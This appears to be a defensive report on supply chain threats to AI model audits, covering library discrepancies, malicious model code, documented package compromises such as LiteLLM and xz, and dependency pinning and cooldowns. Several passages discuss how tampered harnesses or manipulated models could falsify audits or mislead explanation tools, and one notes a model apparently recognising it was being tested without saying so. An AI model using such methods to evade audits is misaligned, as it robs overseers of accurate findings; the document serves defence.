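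Rounding can also hide real mistakes. According to TransformerLens, its wrapped models usually differ from Hugging Face's by less than 0.00005 in 32-bit numbers, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. In bfloat16, the project treats anything under 0.01 as noise. A bug that shifted an output by 0.005 would be obvious in 32 bits but easy to dismiss in bfloat16. The recommended test is to repeat the comparison in 64 bits, where rounding errors shrink about a hundred-millionfold but a bug's effect stays the same size.

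Some discrepancies come from mistakes in adapting a model to new software. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* describes several such mistakes in early versions of Google's Gemma. One version stored each token's position in bfloat16, which rounded both 8190 and 8191 to 8192, so the model could not distinguish those positions.

Chat templates also cause problems. According to TransformerLens, when a wrapped model writes worse than it should, the cause is more often text handling than the calculations. A template may be missing, or the software may add a start marker that the model doesn't expect. Two models with the same architecture can need different settings, so an auditor can't safely copy them from one to the other. A probe that detects whether a model recognizes a test could easily give a different score if the auditor's text lacked the markers found in real users' conversations.

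Updating the software can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that a newer version of transformers changed a GPT-2 model's outputs and caused a loss of performance too large to ignore. Another user traced this to changes in how the library handled attention, which the release notes had not mentioned. The first user needed the update for security reasons. An auditor in the same position would have to choose between keeping a known vulnerability and getting results that no longer match earlier ones.

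The other texts in a batch can affect the result for a given text. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* warns that some models give inconsistent gradients (measures of how the output would respond to changes in the weights) for a text when it is batched with others. Bergson includes a diagnostic that identifies which settings will fix this for a user's model.

Most of these differences are too small to affect a clear finding, and according to the reply on vLLM's forum, they usually don't affect a model's quality. They matter more when a probe's score is close to its threshold, when the model reasons at length, or when the auditor has unknowingly loaded transformed weights. An auditor who is used to small unexplained discrepancies may also not investigate one caused by a tampered library.

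### Code that arrives with a model

Loading a model can run code that someone else has put in its repository. Some models have designs that the transformers library doesn't support, so their repositories include Python files that build the network. Users normally have to allow these files to run by setting `trust_remote_code` to true. Three security advisories from 2026 concern tools that hard-coded this setting to true, so users couldn't choose.

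Two of the advisories are about LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and advises upgrading to version 0.13.0. *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same score and lists versions up to 0.12.3 as affected. It states that no patch was publicly available when it was published, but judging by the version numbers, 0.13.0 appears to fix both.

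The third, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6859*, concerns InstructLab, a tool for training language models. Red Hat rates its severity at 8.8, a preliminary score, and lists no fixed version. It advises people to use only models from trusted sources, check where a model came from, and consider running InstructLab in an isolated environment.

The advisories differ on whether this is a supply chain flaw. INCIBE calls it one. GitLab describes an attacker who can control the path from which LMDeploy loads its model. The operator normally sets that path, so anyone who can change it probably already has some access to the operator's systems, and this looks more like an ordinary break-in. In Red Hat's advisory, the attacker needs no such access and only has to persuade a user to load a malicious model.

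Auditors are unusually exposed to that last kind of attack because their job is to load other people's models, including some they have reason to distrust. The code would run with the same privileges as the program that loaded the model, so it could in principle also alter the library or the activations the auditor planned to study. Tampering with a repository that the auditor already relied on would clearly be a supply chain attack. None of the three advisories reports that anyone has exploited the flaw.

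### How far to trust an explanation

An auditor can load a model correctly, using an untampered library, and still get a misleading explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular tools that estimate which input features led to a decision by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. The researchers built deliberately racist classifiers for data such as criminal records, and the tools' explanations pointed to harmless features instead of race.

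Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested another method, feature visualisation, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). This method generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of an image-recognition network, to show what that part responds to. The researchers modified networks so that these images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process the generated images very differently from natural ones, so the method may mislead people even when nobody has tampered with the network.

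In both demonstrations, the researchers manipulated the model and left the explanation software unchanged, so checking that the software was genuine would not have revealed the manipulation. A tampered library could presumably produce a false explanation of a model that had not been manipulated, but neither team tested that.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also worry about attackers secretly training a model to serve their interests. They recommend searching the weights for malicious patterns and testing the model's behaviour, but consider both defences significantly underdeveloped.

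The leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions somewhat. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving more immediate problems. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, because current safety work increasingly needs interpretability, for example to catch misbehaviour and trace its causes. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into ordinary language has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

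*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training.

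Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings in other ways, such as using different interpretability techniques and changing the prompts. Changing the prompts is a particularly useful check because it doesn't depend on captured activations, whereas two interpretability techniques might agree only because the same faulty hook supplied the activations for both. Outside auditors can try the method on popular open models, for which the team has released trained versions, but they then have to trust two more sets of weights.

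## What public supply chain incidents show

Nearly all the faults described so far were accidents. Attackers have also tampered with software that AI researchers and auditors install, and the organisations they hit have published fairly detailed accounts. The table lists eight cases by date.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | How long it lasted | Known reach | Apparent aim | How it came to light |
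|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | A key left inside software that Codecov had published | Two months, on and off | No total published | Stealing credentials | A customer compared the script's hash with the official one |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | A package on PyPI with the same name as one of PyTorch's own | Five days | Linux users of PyTorch's nightly builds | Stealing keys and files | Not published |
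| xz Utils, 2024 | Probably a contributor with the right to change the code | Several weeks | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux | Probably access to servers | An engineer looked into slow logins |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | A known weakness in the release pipeline, then an old token | About 22 hours in all, over four days | A library with almost 60 million downloads | Mining cryptocurrency | Abuse detection at Google Colab, and users who noticed busy processors |
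| Trivy, March 2026 | A misconfigured pipeline, then credentials that a clean-up had missed | 3 to 12 hours, depending on the component, and again three days later | 76 of the 77 versions of its GitHub add-on, among others | Stealing credentials | Security monitoring flagged odd scripts on build machines |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing credentials, probably stolen through Trivy | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads | Stealing credentials | A bug in the malware froze an engineer's laptop |
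| xinference, April 2026 | Not confirmed | Not published | Three versions | Stealing credentials | Users reported suspicious activity |
| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | A developer's infected device | About three hours | One version | Stealing credentials | Security researchers found the wider attack |

### The earlier cases

Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Customers uploaded the results by running a Codecov script on the machines that built and tested their code. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker found a storage key in a Docker image, a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run, and used the key to change the script. The changed script also sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and API keys. The attacker later accessed some of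 the source code of Rapid7, a security company, according to Security Magazine.

The attack began on January 31, 2021, and Codecov discovered it on April 1, according to both Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) and CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021). Codecov's update reports 108 periods in those two months when customers could have downloaded the altered script. Anyone who inspected the script between those periods would have found nothing wrong. The customer who caught the change was routinely comparing the script's hash with the one on GitHub. Codecov had always offered a way to do this but later admitted that it hadn't properly documented the process. It seems that nobody else reported a mismatch during those two months.

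The torchtriton attack affected PyTorch, which most interpretability libraries run on. PyTorch's developers distributed torchtriton, a component of their experimental nightly builds, from their own package index. PyTorch (2022) reports that someone put a malicious package of the same name on PyPI, and that Python's installer gave PyPI precedence. People who used stable releases were not affected. For those who were, the malicious program ran only if their code explicitly imported the component.

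In a notice, the uploader claimed to be looking for vulnerable companies and to have collected only details such as the machine's name, and promised to delete the data. But SC Media reported that the program also took SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It could also upload up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. An auditor's home directory might well contain unpublished test questions, which would be exposed whatever the uploader's motive.

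xz Utils is a set of data compression tools found on most Linux systems. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to hidden code in xz that intervened in the login process, probably to let an attacker in. Part of that code was in the release archives but not in the public source.

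Other attackers in the table used stolen credentials or posed as a legitimate package, but the xz attacker was probably a trusted contributor. Freund thought a hijacked account was less likely because whoever added the files had also discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. The backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, and it only worked on some kinds of Linux system. Freund found it before most Linux distributions had adopted the compromised version, because one slow step made him curious.

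The attackers who compromised Ultralytics' popular image recognition library wanted computing power. Their malicious versions downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency. According to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), they used a weakness in the release pipeline that someone had already reported. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* shows that they were hard to stop. The first malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. A second appeared about three and a half hours after the first was removed and stayed up for an hour. Two days later the attackers published two more, which were available for about eight hours.

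PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators told the two waves apart. Ultralytics published attestations, signed statements about which source and pipeline had produced each package. The first two malicious versions had them, so investigators knew the attackers had inserted the code in the source or during the build. The later two had none, because the attackers had uploaded them directly with an old token the project had never revoked. Users and Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines, noticed the problem because mining keeps a processor busy, but an attacker who only wanted to change a few test scores would need almost no computing power.

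### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known security weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build their code. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured pipeline and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

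On March 19, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. Projects that had used the same old version for years, and identified it by its label, received new code even though the label, release date and description had not changed.

CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes how the added code collected credentials and then let the real scanner run and produce its usual output. The scan results therefore would not have alerted anyone. CrowdStrike's engineers noticed the attack when warnings about scripts on their customers' build machines spiked.

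Aqua removed the malicious files within hours, but the attackers got back in. On March 22, they published two more infected versions on Docker Hub, a public store of Docker images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected images between March 19 and 23 that their credentials might have been stolen.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how the attackers used credentials from one project to break into others. From March 20 they spread through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. On March 23 they compromised the GitHub add-on for KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx, another security company. They compromised LiteLLM on March 24 and a Python package from the telephone company Telnyx on March 27. The malware contained the name TeamPCP, a group already known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua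 says the label could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible because the methods resemble the group's earlier work.

LiteLLM was running Trivy to check its own code. In their account of what went wrong, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run the company, name three causes:

- The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install.
- The scan ran in the same environment as every other step.
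- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

They believe that the infected scanner read those credentials and that the attackers then used them to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. The attackers never put malicious code in the main branch of LiteLLM's source on GitHub, so an auditor who read that source before installing the package would not have found it.

According to Datadog, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program used LiteLLM's gateway component. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. Someone could therefore have had their credentials stolen without ever using LiteLLM, because another program had installed it.

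The LiteLLM attack came to light when it infected the laptop of an engineer at FutureSearch, whose *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the whole investigation. At 10:58 UTC, a plug-in in the engineer's code editor downloaded LiteLLM version 1.82.8, which had been on PyPI for six minutes. A mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself endlessly. About 11,000 processes brought the laptop to a halt, and the engineer forced it to shut down at 11:09.

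The engineer then asked Claude Code what had happened. It first attributed the problem to its own runaway processes and said the suspicious commands were not malware. It found the malicious file at 11:40, after the engineer asked more questions. The engineer's main project was unaffected because it was pinned to an older version of LiteLLM. The infected copy had come in through the editor. An auditor could pin the dependencies of an evaluation harness in the same way and still lose an audit's API keys through another program on the same laptop.

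The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that without the bug, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer (InfoQ, 2026). He is probably right, though it's impossible to know how much longer. Other security companies were already looking for the same attackers, and PyPI received 13 reports from users.

### How long, and how many?

LiteLLM said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and news reports were still repeating that figure in August. But according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked installation by quarantining the project after 2 hours 32 minutes.

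FutureSearch's record supports PyPI's account. The first malicious version was uploaded at 10:39 UTC, so a 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19. But at 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI to confirm that it was infected, then emailed PyPI's security team. That was 1 hour 19 minutes after the first upload, so this email may well have been the first report that PyPI counted.

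LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package with Python's installer between 10:39 and 16:00 that they may be affected, which is a longer window than the company's headline figure. An auditor who relied on the headline figure to check whether an audit was affected would have wrongly cleared a machine that installed LiteLLM at noon.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, partly because nearly half of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. The number of downloads doesn't equal the number of victims, because build systems often install the same package many times a day, and some downloads come from mirrors and security scanners that never run the code.

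A much larger estimate appeared in August. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. It named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected. CloudSEK describes the figures as a reconstruction of who was exposed and cautions that they need independent verification.

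CloudSEK's number of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's number of downloads. One download can serve several pipelines if an organisation keeps its own copy, but CloudSEK's figure probably includes many pipelines that could have received the malicious code but did not, so citing it as a count of confirmed thefts would be a mistake.

### xinference and Mistral

Xinference is software for running open models on one's own machines. On April 22, Satou (2026) reported in *TeamPCP strikes again* that three versions on PyPI contained code to steal credentials. The maintainers withdrew them after users complained of suspicious behaviour, including searches for passwords.

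The xinference malware contained a line crediting TeamPCP, and Satou, who works for the security company JFrog, attributed the attack to the group. TeamPCP denied it the same day and blamed a copycat. Satou had found differences from the LiteLLM malware, including that the xinference version did not encrypt what it stole or try to stay on the machine after the package was removed. But the two versions looked for much the same things to steal. Both explanations fit this evidence, since anyone could have copied the LiteLLM malware once it was public, and TeamPCP's denial is not reliable.

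In May, a self-spreading attack moved through hundreds of packages after attackers compromised TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the attack reached a Mistral developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's packages. The Python version was available for about three hours on May 12 and stole credentials from Linux machines when a program imported it. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they relied on a missing file. Mistral found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

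The same wave also hit guardrails-ai, a library for checking what goes into and comes out of language models, according to SafeDep.

### Why auditors should care

None of these attackers is known to have targeted auditors, but an auditor could easily have installed several of the packages. Exposure depended on fairly small choices. Inspect's setup normally includes a package from the company whose model is being tested, so someone using Inspect on a Mistral model in May could have installed the malicious version of Mistral's package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral attack explains that LiteLLM contacts Mistral directly and never uses that package, so someone who reached the same model through LiteLLM was safe. In the March attack, the LiteLLM user could have been exposed, while the Inspect user with Mistral's package was safe.

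LiteLLM can also be installed as a transitive dependency. The company's March advisory mentions agent frameworks and tools for coordinating language models as possible routes, but names no evaluation harness. Auditors who test a model as an agent often install such frameworks. To check whether they were exposed, they would need a record of every package on their machines that day, including those installed as dependencies of other packages.

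Codecov, Trivy and KICS are all tools for checking other software, which is probably part of why attackers targeted them. A checking tool usually runs automatically, has access to whatever it checks, and often runs on machines that hold valuable credentials. It also belongs to the part of the process that people trust most. LiteLLM had added Trivy to make its releases safer, but attackers used the scanner to gain the means to publish malicious ones. Evaluation harnesses are attractive to attackers for the same reasons.

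Several victims also left a credential working after they had reason to replace it. Ultralytics left an old token active, and Aqua did not replace some credentials after the February break-in. LiteLLM was compromised again in October 2026 through a key that it had accidentally published in May and not revoked (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). A project's announcement that it has dealt with an attack is therefore weak evidence that its next release is safe.

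### Has anyone used a compromised tool to hide what a model does?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an attacker compromising an audit tool to conceal an AI model's behaviour. The attackers in the cases above wanted credentials, files, computing power or access to servers.

In two of the cases, attackers had enough control over a checking tool to try to falsify its results, but there is no sign that they tried. The Trivy attackers controlled a scanner and could presumably have made it report fewer problems. They left its findings alone, and the accurate output helped them stay hidden. Codecov is confident that its attacker's only change to the script was the one that stole data, so its customers' test results were probably correct too.

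Attackers usually have more to gain from stealing credentials than from falsifying an audit. Stealing cloud keys works against almost any victim, and a stolen key is useful within minutes and may give the attacker access to another software project. Someone who wants to falsify an audit has to know which tools the auditors use, change the right result by a believable amount, and keep the change secret for as long as the result matters. They also need a reason to target a particular model. The developer would have the clearest motive, but it would be risking its business, and it may have easier ways to influence an audit, such as restricting what the auditors can see. A rival might want to make the model look dangerous. Few audits so far have had large enough consequences to justify the effort.

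The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because falsification would be hard to notice. In a hypothetical example, if attackers had falsified five audits and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none had become public. For five thefts that each had a 90% chance of becoming public, that chance would be one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). But even at 10% each, 50 falsified audits would almost certainly have produced at least one public case. The public record therefore makes widespread falsification unlikely, but it can't rule out a handful of cases.

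Real attacks have already used some of the techniques that someone carefully falsifying evaluation results would need. The xz backdoor stayed inactive under some of the tools an investigator might use. During the March 2026 campaign, the attackers also distributed a script that checked a machine's time zone and language settings. According to Datadog, it destroyed data on machines that appeared to be Iranian and installed a backdoor on certain others. A tampered harness could in principle be just as selective and give false results only for one developer's models, but nobody has reported finding such a harness.

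Similar attacks that falsify evaluation scores could be harder to notice. Some of these attacks came to light through a frozen laptop, a slow login or a busy processor, but code that changes a few marks might cause none of these side effects. Security monitoring caught the Trivy attack because the scripts were collecting credentials and sending them out, which an attacker doesn't need to do to falsify a score. Codecov's customer checked a file's hash, which would work just as well against falsification because the hash changes whenever the file does.

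## Fixing exactly which software is installed

An installer fetches the newest version of a package unless the user specifies another. Two auditors who ran the same command to install LiteLLM an hour apart on March 24, 2026 could therefore have received different code, and only one might have had their credentials stolen.

Auditors can avoid this by deciding beforehand exactly which files to install. The work has seven steps: list every component, remove those the audit doesn't need, lock the rest to exact files, install them from a mirror that the auditors control, lock the container images in the same way, wait before adopting new releases, and archive the environment with the results. These steps ensure that everyone working on the audit runs the same software and that someone can examine it later, but they can't show that the software is free of malicious code.

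### Listing and removing components

A software bill of materials lists every component in a piece of software, with its version and often its supplier and hash. An audit's list starts with the harness and its direct and transitive dependencies. It should also cover things that Python's package managers don't install, such as graphics drivers, container images, models and datasets. It should include other programs on the same machine too, since FutureSearch's infected copy of LiteLLM came in through a code editor.

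The list may contain packages that the auditors did not knowingly choose. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and did not trace those that depend on it through another package. A list also makes known vulnerabilities easier to look up. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, had Claude Code build a tool that takes a project's list of requirements and shows the vulnerabilities reported for them in OSV.dev, a public database.

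The March attack on LiteLLM showed that a package can do harm just by being installed, so unused packages are worth removing. One malicious version did this through a .pth file, a small configuration file that Python reads at start-up. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, gives a command that searches an installation for such files. An auditor who is testing one model through its developer's own API often doesn't need a gateway library such as LiteLLM.

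### Locking versions with hashes

A project can allow any version of a package, allow a range of versions, or require exactly one, which is called pinning. FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. Most of these set a minimum version but no maximum.

Pinning only the packages that an auditor installs by name leaves their dependencies free to change. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how the dependencies of JavaScript projects would have changed over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, it also increased exposure to malicious updates. The increase comes from how npm's installer chooses versions. npm can install several versions of one package side by side, which Python's installers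 normally don't do, so this result may not apply to an evaluation harness written in Python, though its transitive dependencies would still be unpinned.

A lock file fixes the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency and records a hash of each file. The installer calculates the hash of whatever it downloads and rejects any file that doesn't match. Lock files get long quickly. When Willison used pip, Python's standard installer, to lock two packages, the resulting file had 519 lines.

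A lock file must include hashes as well as version numbers. Python users often list their installed packages with the command `pip freeze`, but PyPI warns that this records only names and versions. A single release on PyPI can include several files, such as a source archive and ready-built packages for different versions of Python. Until July 2026, anyone who could publish a project could also add files to its old releases, so an auditor who reinstalled a three-year-old version might have received a file uploaded the day before. With a lock file, the installer would have rejected that file because its hash was not listed.

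PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (PyPI, 2026) says this is meant to stop attackers from using stolen credentials to poison old, stable releases, though PyPI knows of no case of this happening. Some projects had been adding files late to support new versions of Python. According to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers, 1,295 projects had added a file 14 or more days after a release in roughly the past year. But among the 15,000 most popular packages, PyPI found only 56 that had added support for Python 3.14 that late. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because closed releases have no formal definition and software cannot check whether a release is closed. Attackers with stolen credentials can still add files during the first 14 days, so auditors also need hashes.

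They also need to check that their package manager installs the versions in the lock file. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers, including two for Python. Poetry stopped with an error if the lock file conflicted with the project's stated requirements. Pipenv's ordinary install command could replace the locked versions with new ones and silently rewrite the lock file. To prevent this, users had to add the `--deploy` option or run `pipenv sync`. With pip, the `--require-hashes` option rejects any package without a listed hash.

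A lock file protects only the installation it was made for. Someone who installs a harness from PyPI doesn't get any lock file its developers use for their own work, so each audit team has to make its own.

### How many installs take the newest version?

PyPI used the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to estimate how common unpinned installation is. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, and the malicious versions were available for 152 minutes:

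1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 expected installs

119,000 malicious downloads ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

Nearly half of all installs therefore seem to have been of the newest version. The two ends of the weekly range give 53% and 39%, close to the 40–50% that PyPI reports.

The biggest assumption is that LiteLLM's installs ran at their weekly average during the attack. The attack took place on a Tuesday between 10:39 and 13:11 UTC, which is working hours in Europe but early morning in most of the United States. If the true rate was 2,500 a minute, the unpinned share falls to 31%. The estimate also uses downloads to count installs, so it misses machines that may have reinstalled an older version from a saved copy, which makes the unpinned share look larger. It also assumes that everyone who got a malicious version had let the installer choose it, but a few people, including the FutureSearch engineer, downloaded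 one on purpose to examine it.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 malicious downloads in 46 minutes, or 60% of installs, assuming 1,700 a minute. It stopped counting at 11:25, when it believed PyPI had quarantined the package, but its engineer's later download shows that the malicious versions were still available. Its count is therefore compatible with PyPI's larger total, and the two sources differ more on how long the attack lasted than on the number of downloads. FutureSearch also found that uv, a newer installer that people often use with lock files, accounted for a disproportionate share of downloads of safe versions, while pip accounted for most downloads of malicious ones.

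### Mirrors and containers

An installer that uses a lock file can still download packages from PyPI. Mozilla.ai recommends a private mirror that holds only vetted versions, so that nothing else can reach the machines. Mozilla.ai offers a competitor to LiteLLM and ends its advice with a guide to switching, but this recommendation applies to any package. A mirror also keeps copies of files that the public registry later removes.

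The mirror has to be selective. One that automatically copied every new release would have copied the malicious LiteLLM versions and might have kept serving them after PyPI removed them. Auditors should also keep checking hashes, because someone could tamper with the mirror. Gamage and colleagues similarly say that hashes are still useful for Go projects that store their dependencies locally, if the local copy might not be trustworthy.

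Harnesses often run a model's commands inside a container, and the Docker or similar image that starts the container also needs to be fixed. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest" or "v2", but its publisher, or someone with the publisher's credentials, can point that tag at a different image. Using the image's digest instead avoids this problem, because a digest is a hash of the image's contents and always refers to the same image.

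Auditors who build their own images also have to lock the packages inside them. LiteLLM reports that its official image was safe in March because it used pinned dependencies. People who built an image with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM during the attack may have included the malware, and pinning that image by its digest would then have given them the same infected image every time.

The same applies to add-ons for build services. PyPI advises projects to identify these by the hash of a particular change to the source code, because version tags can be moved, as the Trivy attackers did with 76 of them.

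### Waiting before installing a new release

An auditor who is making or updating a lock file has to choose which versions to put in it. A dependency cooldown excludes any version that has not yet been public for a set time, such as three days, so that other people have a chance to find malicious code first. The table tests a three-day cooldown against known attacks:

| Attack | Time before removal or discovery | Would three days have been enough? |
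|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | About 12 hours for the longest-lived version | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | 5 days | Only for the first three days |
| Trivy's version labels, March 2026 | Up to 12 hours | No, because the labels looked old |
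| xz Utils, 2024 | 34 days | No |

The figure for chalk and debug, two very popular JavaScript packages, comes from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The figure for Axios, which JavaScript programs use to make web requests, comes from Datadog Security Labs. Broader reviews show a similar pattern. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a study by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

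A seven-day cooldown would have kept out torchtriton, but even a month-long one would not have kept out the xz backdoor. Linux distributions already have delays. Debian, for example, holds most new packages in its "unstable" version for two to ten days before they move to "testing", and its stable version gets updates through a separate process. These stages didn't reveal the xz backdoor, but they probably helped keep it out of most stable systems.

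Nobody has shown which cooldown period is best. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted a cooldown, most often of seven days. In July, GitHub made three days Dependabot's default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't establish either as optimal.

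For audits, the longer period is probably worth the small extra delay in most cases. But it may not help much against falsified results, which could easily go unnoticed for more than a week. Datadog also warns that as cooldowns become more common, attackers may program their malware to wait.

A cooldown also delays security fixes. PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities, and bypassing it when a fix is urgent. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, bypass the cooldown by default for security updates. With pip, the user can set the waiting period to zero and name the exact version that contains the fix. That setting applies to the whole command, so pip might also install brand-new versions of the package's dependencies. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the other packages locked, or by using uv, which allows an exception for a single package.

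Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that cooldowns work only because other people install new releases first and get hacked. The LiteLLM attack partly supports this, since it was discovered on a victim's laptop. But security companies and volunteers also scan new releases without waiting for victims, and PyPI automatically quarantined the malicious Telnyx versions after trusted reporters flagged them. In any case, an audit machine that holds a developer's confidential material is a poor place to try out new releases.

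Most of the tools that auditors use now support cooldowns:

| Tool | Support for delaying new releases |
|---|---|
| pip | A fixed cut-off date since version 26.0 (January 2026), and a rolling period since 26.1 (April 2026) |
| uv | Both, with rolling periods since version 0.9.17 (December 2025) |
| Poetry | Since version 2.4.0 |
| conda | Still under discussion |
| Mamba, an alternative to conda | Since version 2.9.0 (August 2026) |
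| Dependabot | Optional since July 2025, and three days by default since July 2026 |

Nesbitt adds that Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, now waits two hours before automatically updating extensions. That delay would have been too short for the March LiteLLM attack, and it doesn't apply to first-time installs. Administrators can set a longer one.

### When to update a frozen harness

Ordinary software projects lock their dependencies but expect to update them regularly. Evaluators have a reason to avoid updates, because scores from March and October are only comparable if the tools measured the same thing both times. But freezing a harness also preserves its bugs. A team that locked Inspect at the end of August 2026 would have missed that autumn's fixes for garbled verdicts, misread multiple-choice answers and the wrong model acting as judge. Its scores would have been consistent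 with each other but possibly all wrong in the same way.

Auditors may have to update anyway when a new model comes out. A model with a new design may need a new adapter in the interpretability library, and one with a new request format may need a new version of the provider's package. The update may be only hours old, and audits before a model's launch leave little time to wait out a cooldown. It makes sense to exempt only the package that supports the model from the cooldown, read the changes in it, and leave everything else locked.

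To find out how much an update to the tools affects scores, auditors can run an older model with both the old and new tools. Suppose the older model scored 60% with the old tools and a new model scores 66% with the new ones. If the older model scores 64% with the new tools, only two of the six points reflect a difference between the models, ignoring chance variation. If the older model is no longer available, auditors can apply the new scorer to its saved replies, which would reveal a change in scoring but not in the prompts.

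Auditors should make security updates separately from scoring changes where possible, so that an unexpected score has fewer possible causes. If a published result depended on a bug, they need to correct the result instead of keeping the bug for the sake of comparison.

### Archiving the environment

After the audit, auditors should store the lock file, bill of materials, package files and container images with the results. A lock file alone may not be enough to rebuild the environment, because the files it names can disappear. For example, PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions, so someone with only a hash could show that they had installed one but could no longer download it from PyPI to see what it did.

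Hashes also help confirm that an installation was not compromised. After the March attack, LiteLLM published the hashes of earlier releases that it had compared with its source code. An auditor whose lock file recorded hashes could check them against that list in minutes, while one who had recorded only the version number would first have to find the installed files.

Recording the installation date is a poor substitute for recording exactly what was installed. Nesbitt explains that a fixed cut-off date limits an installer to versions that existed at that moment, so the same command should give the same result months later. This works only if none of those versions have since been removed. An unpinned installation at noon on March 24, 2026 would have fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8, which was malicious. Repeating it today with the same cut-off would fetch 1.82.6, and the rebuilt environment would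 look clean.

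## Checking where a build came from: signatures, attestations and reproducible builds

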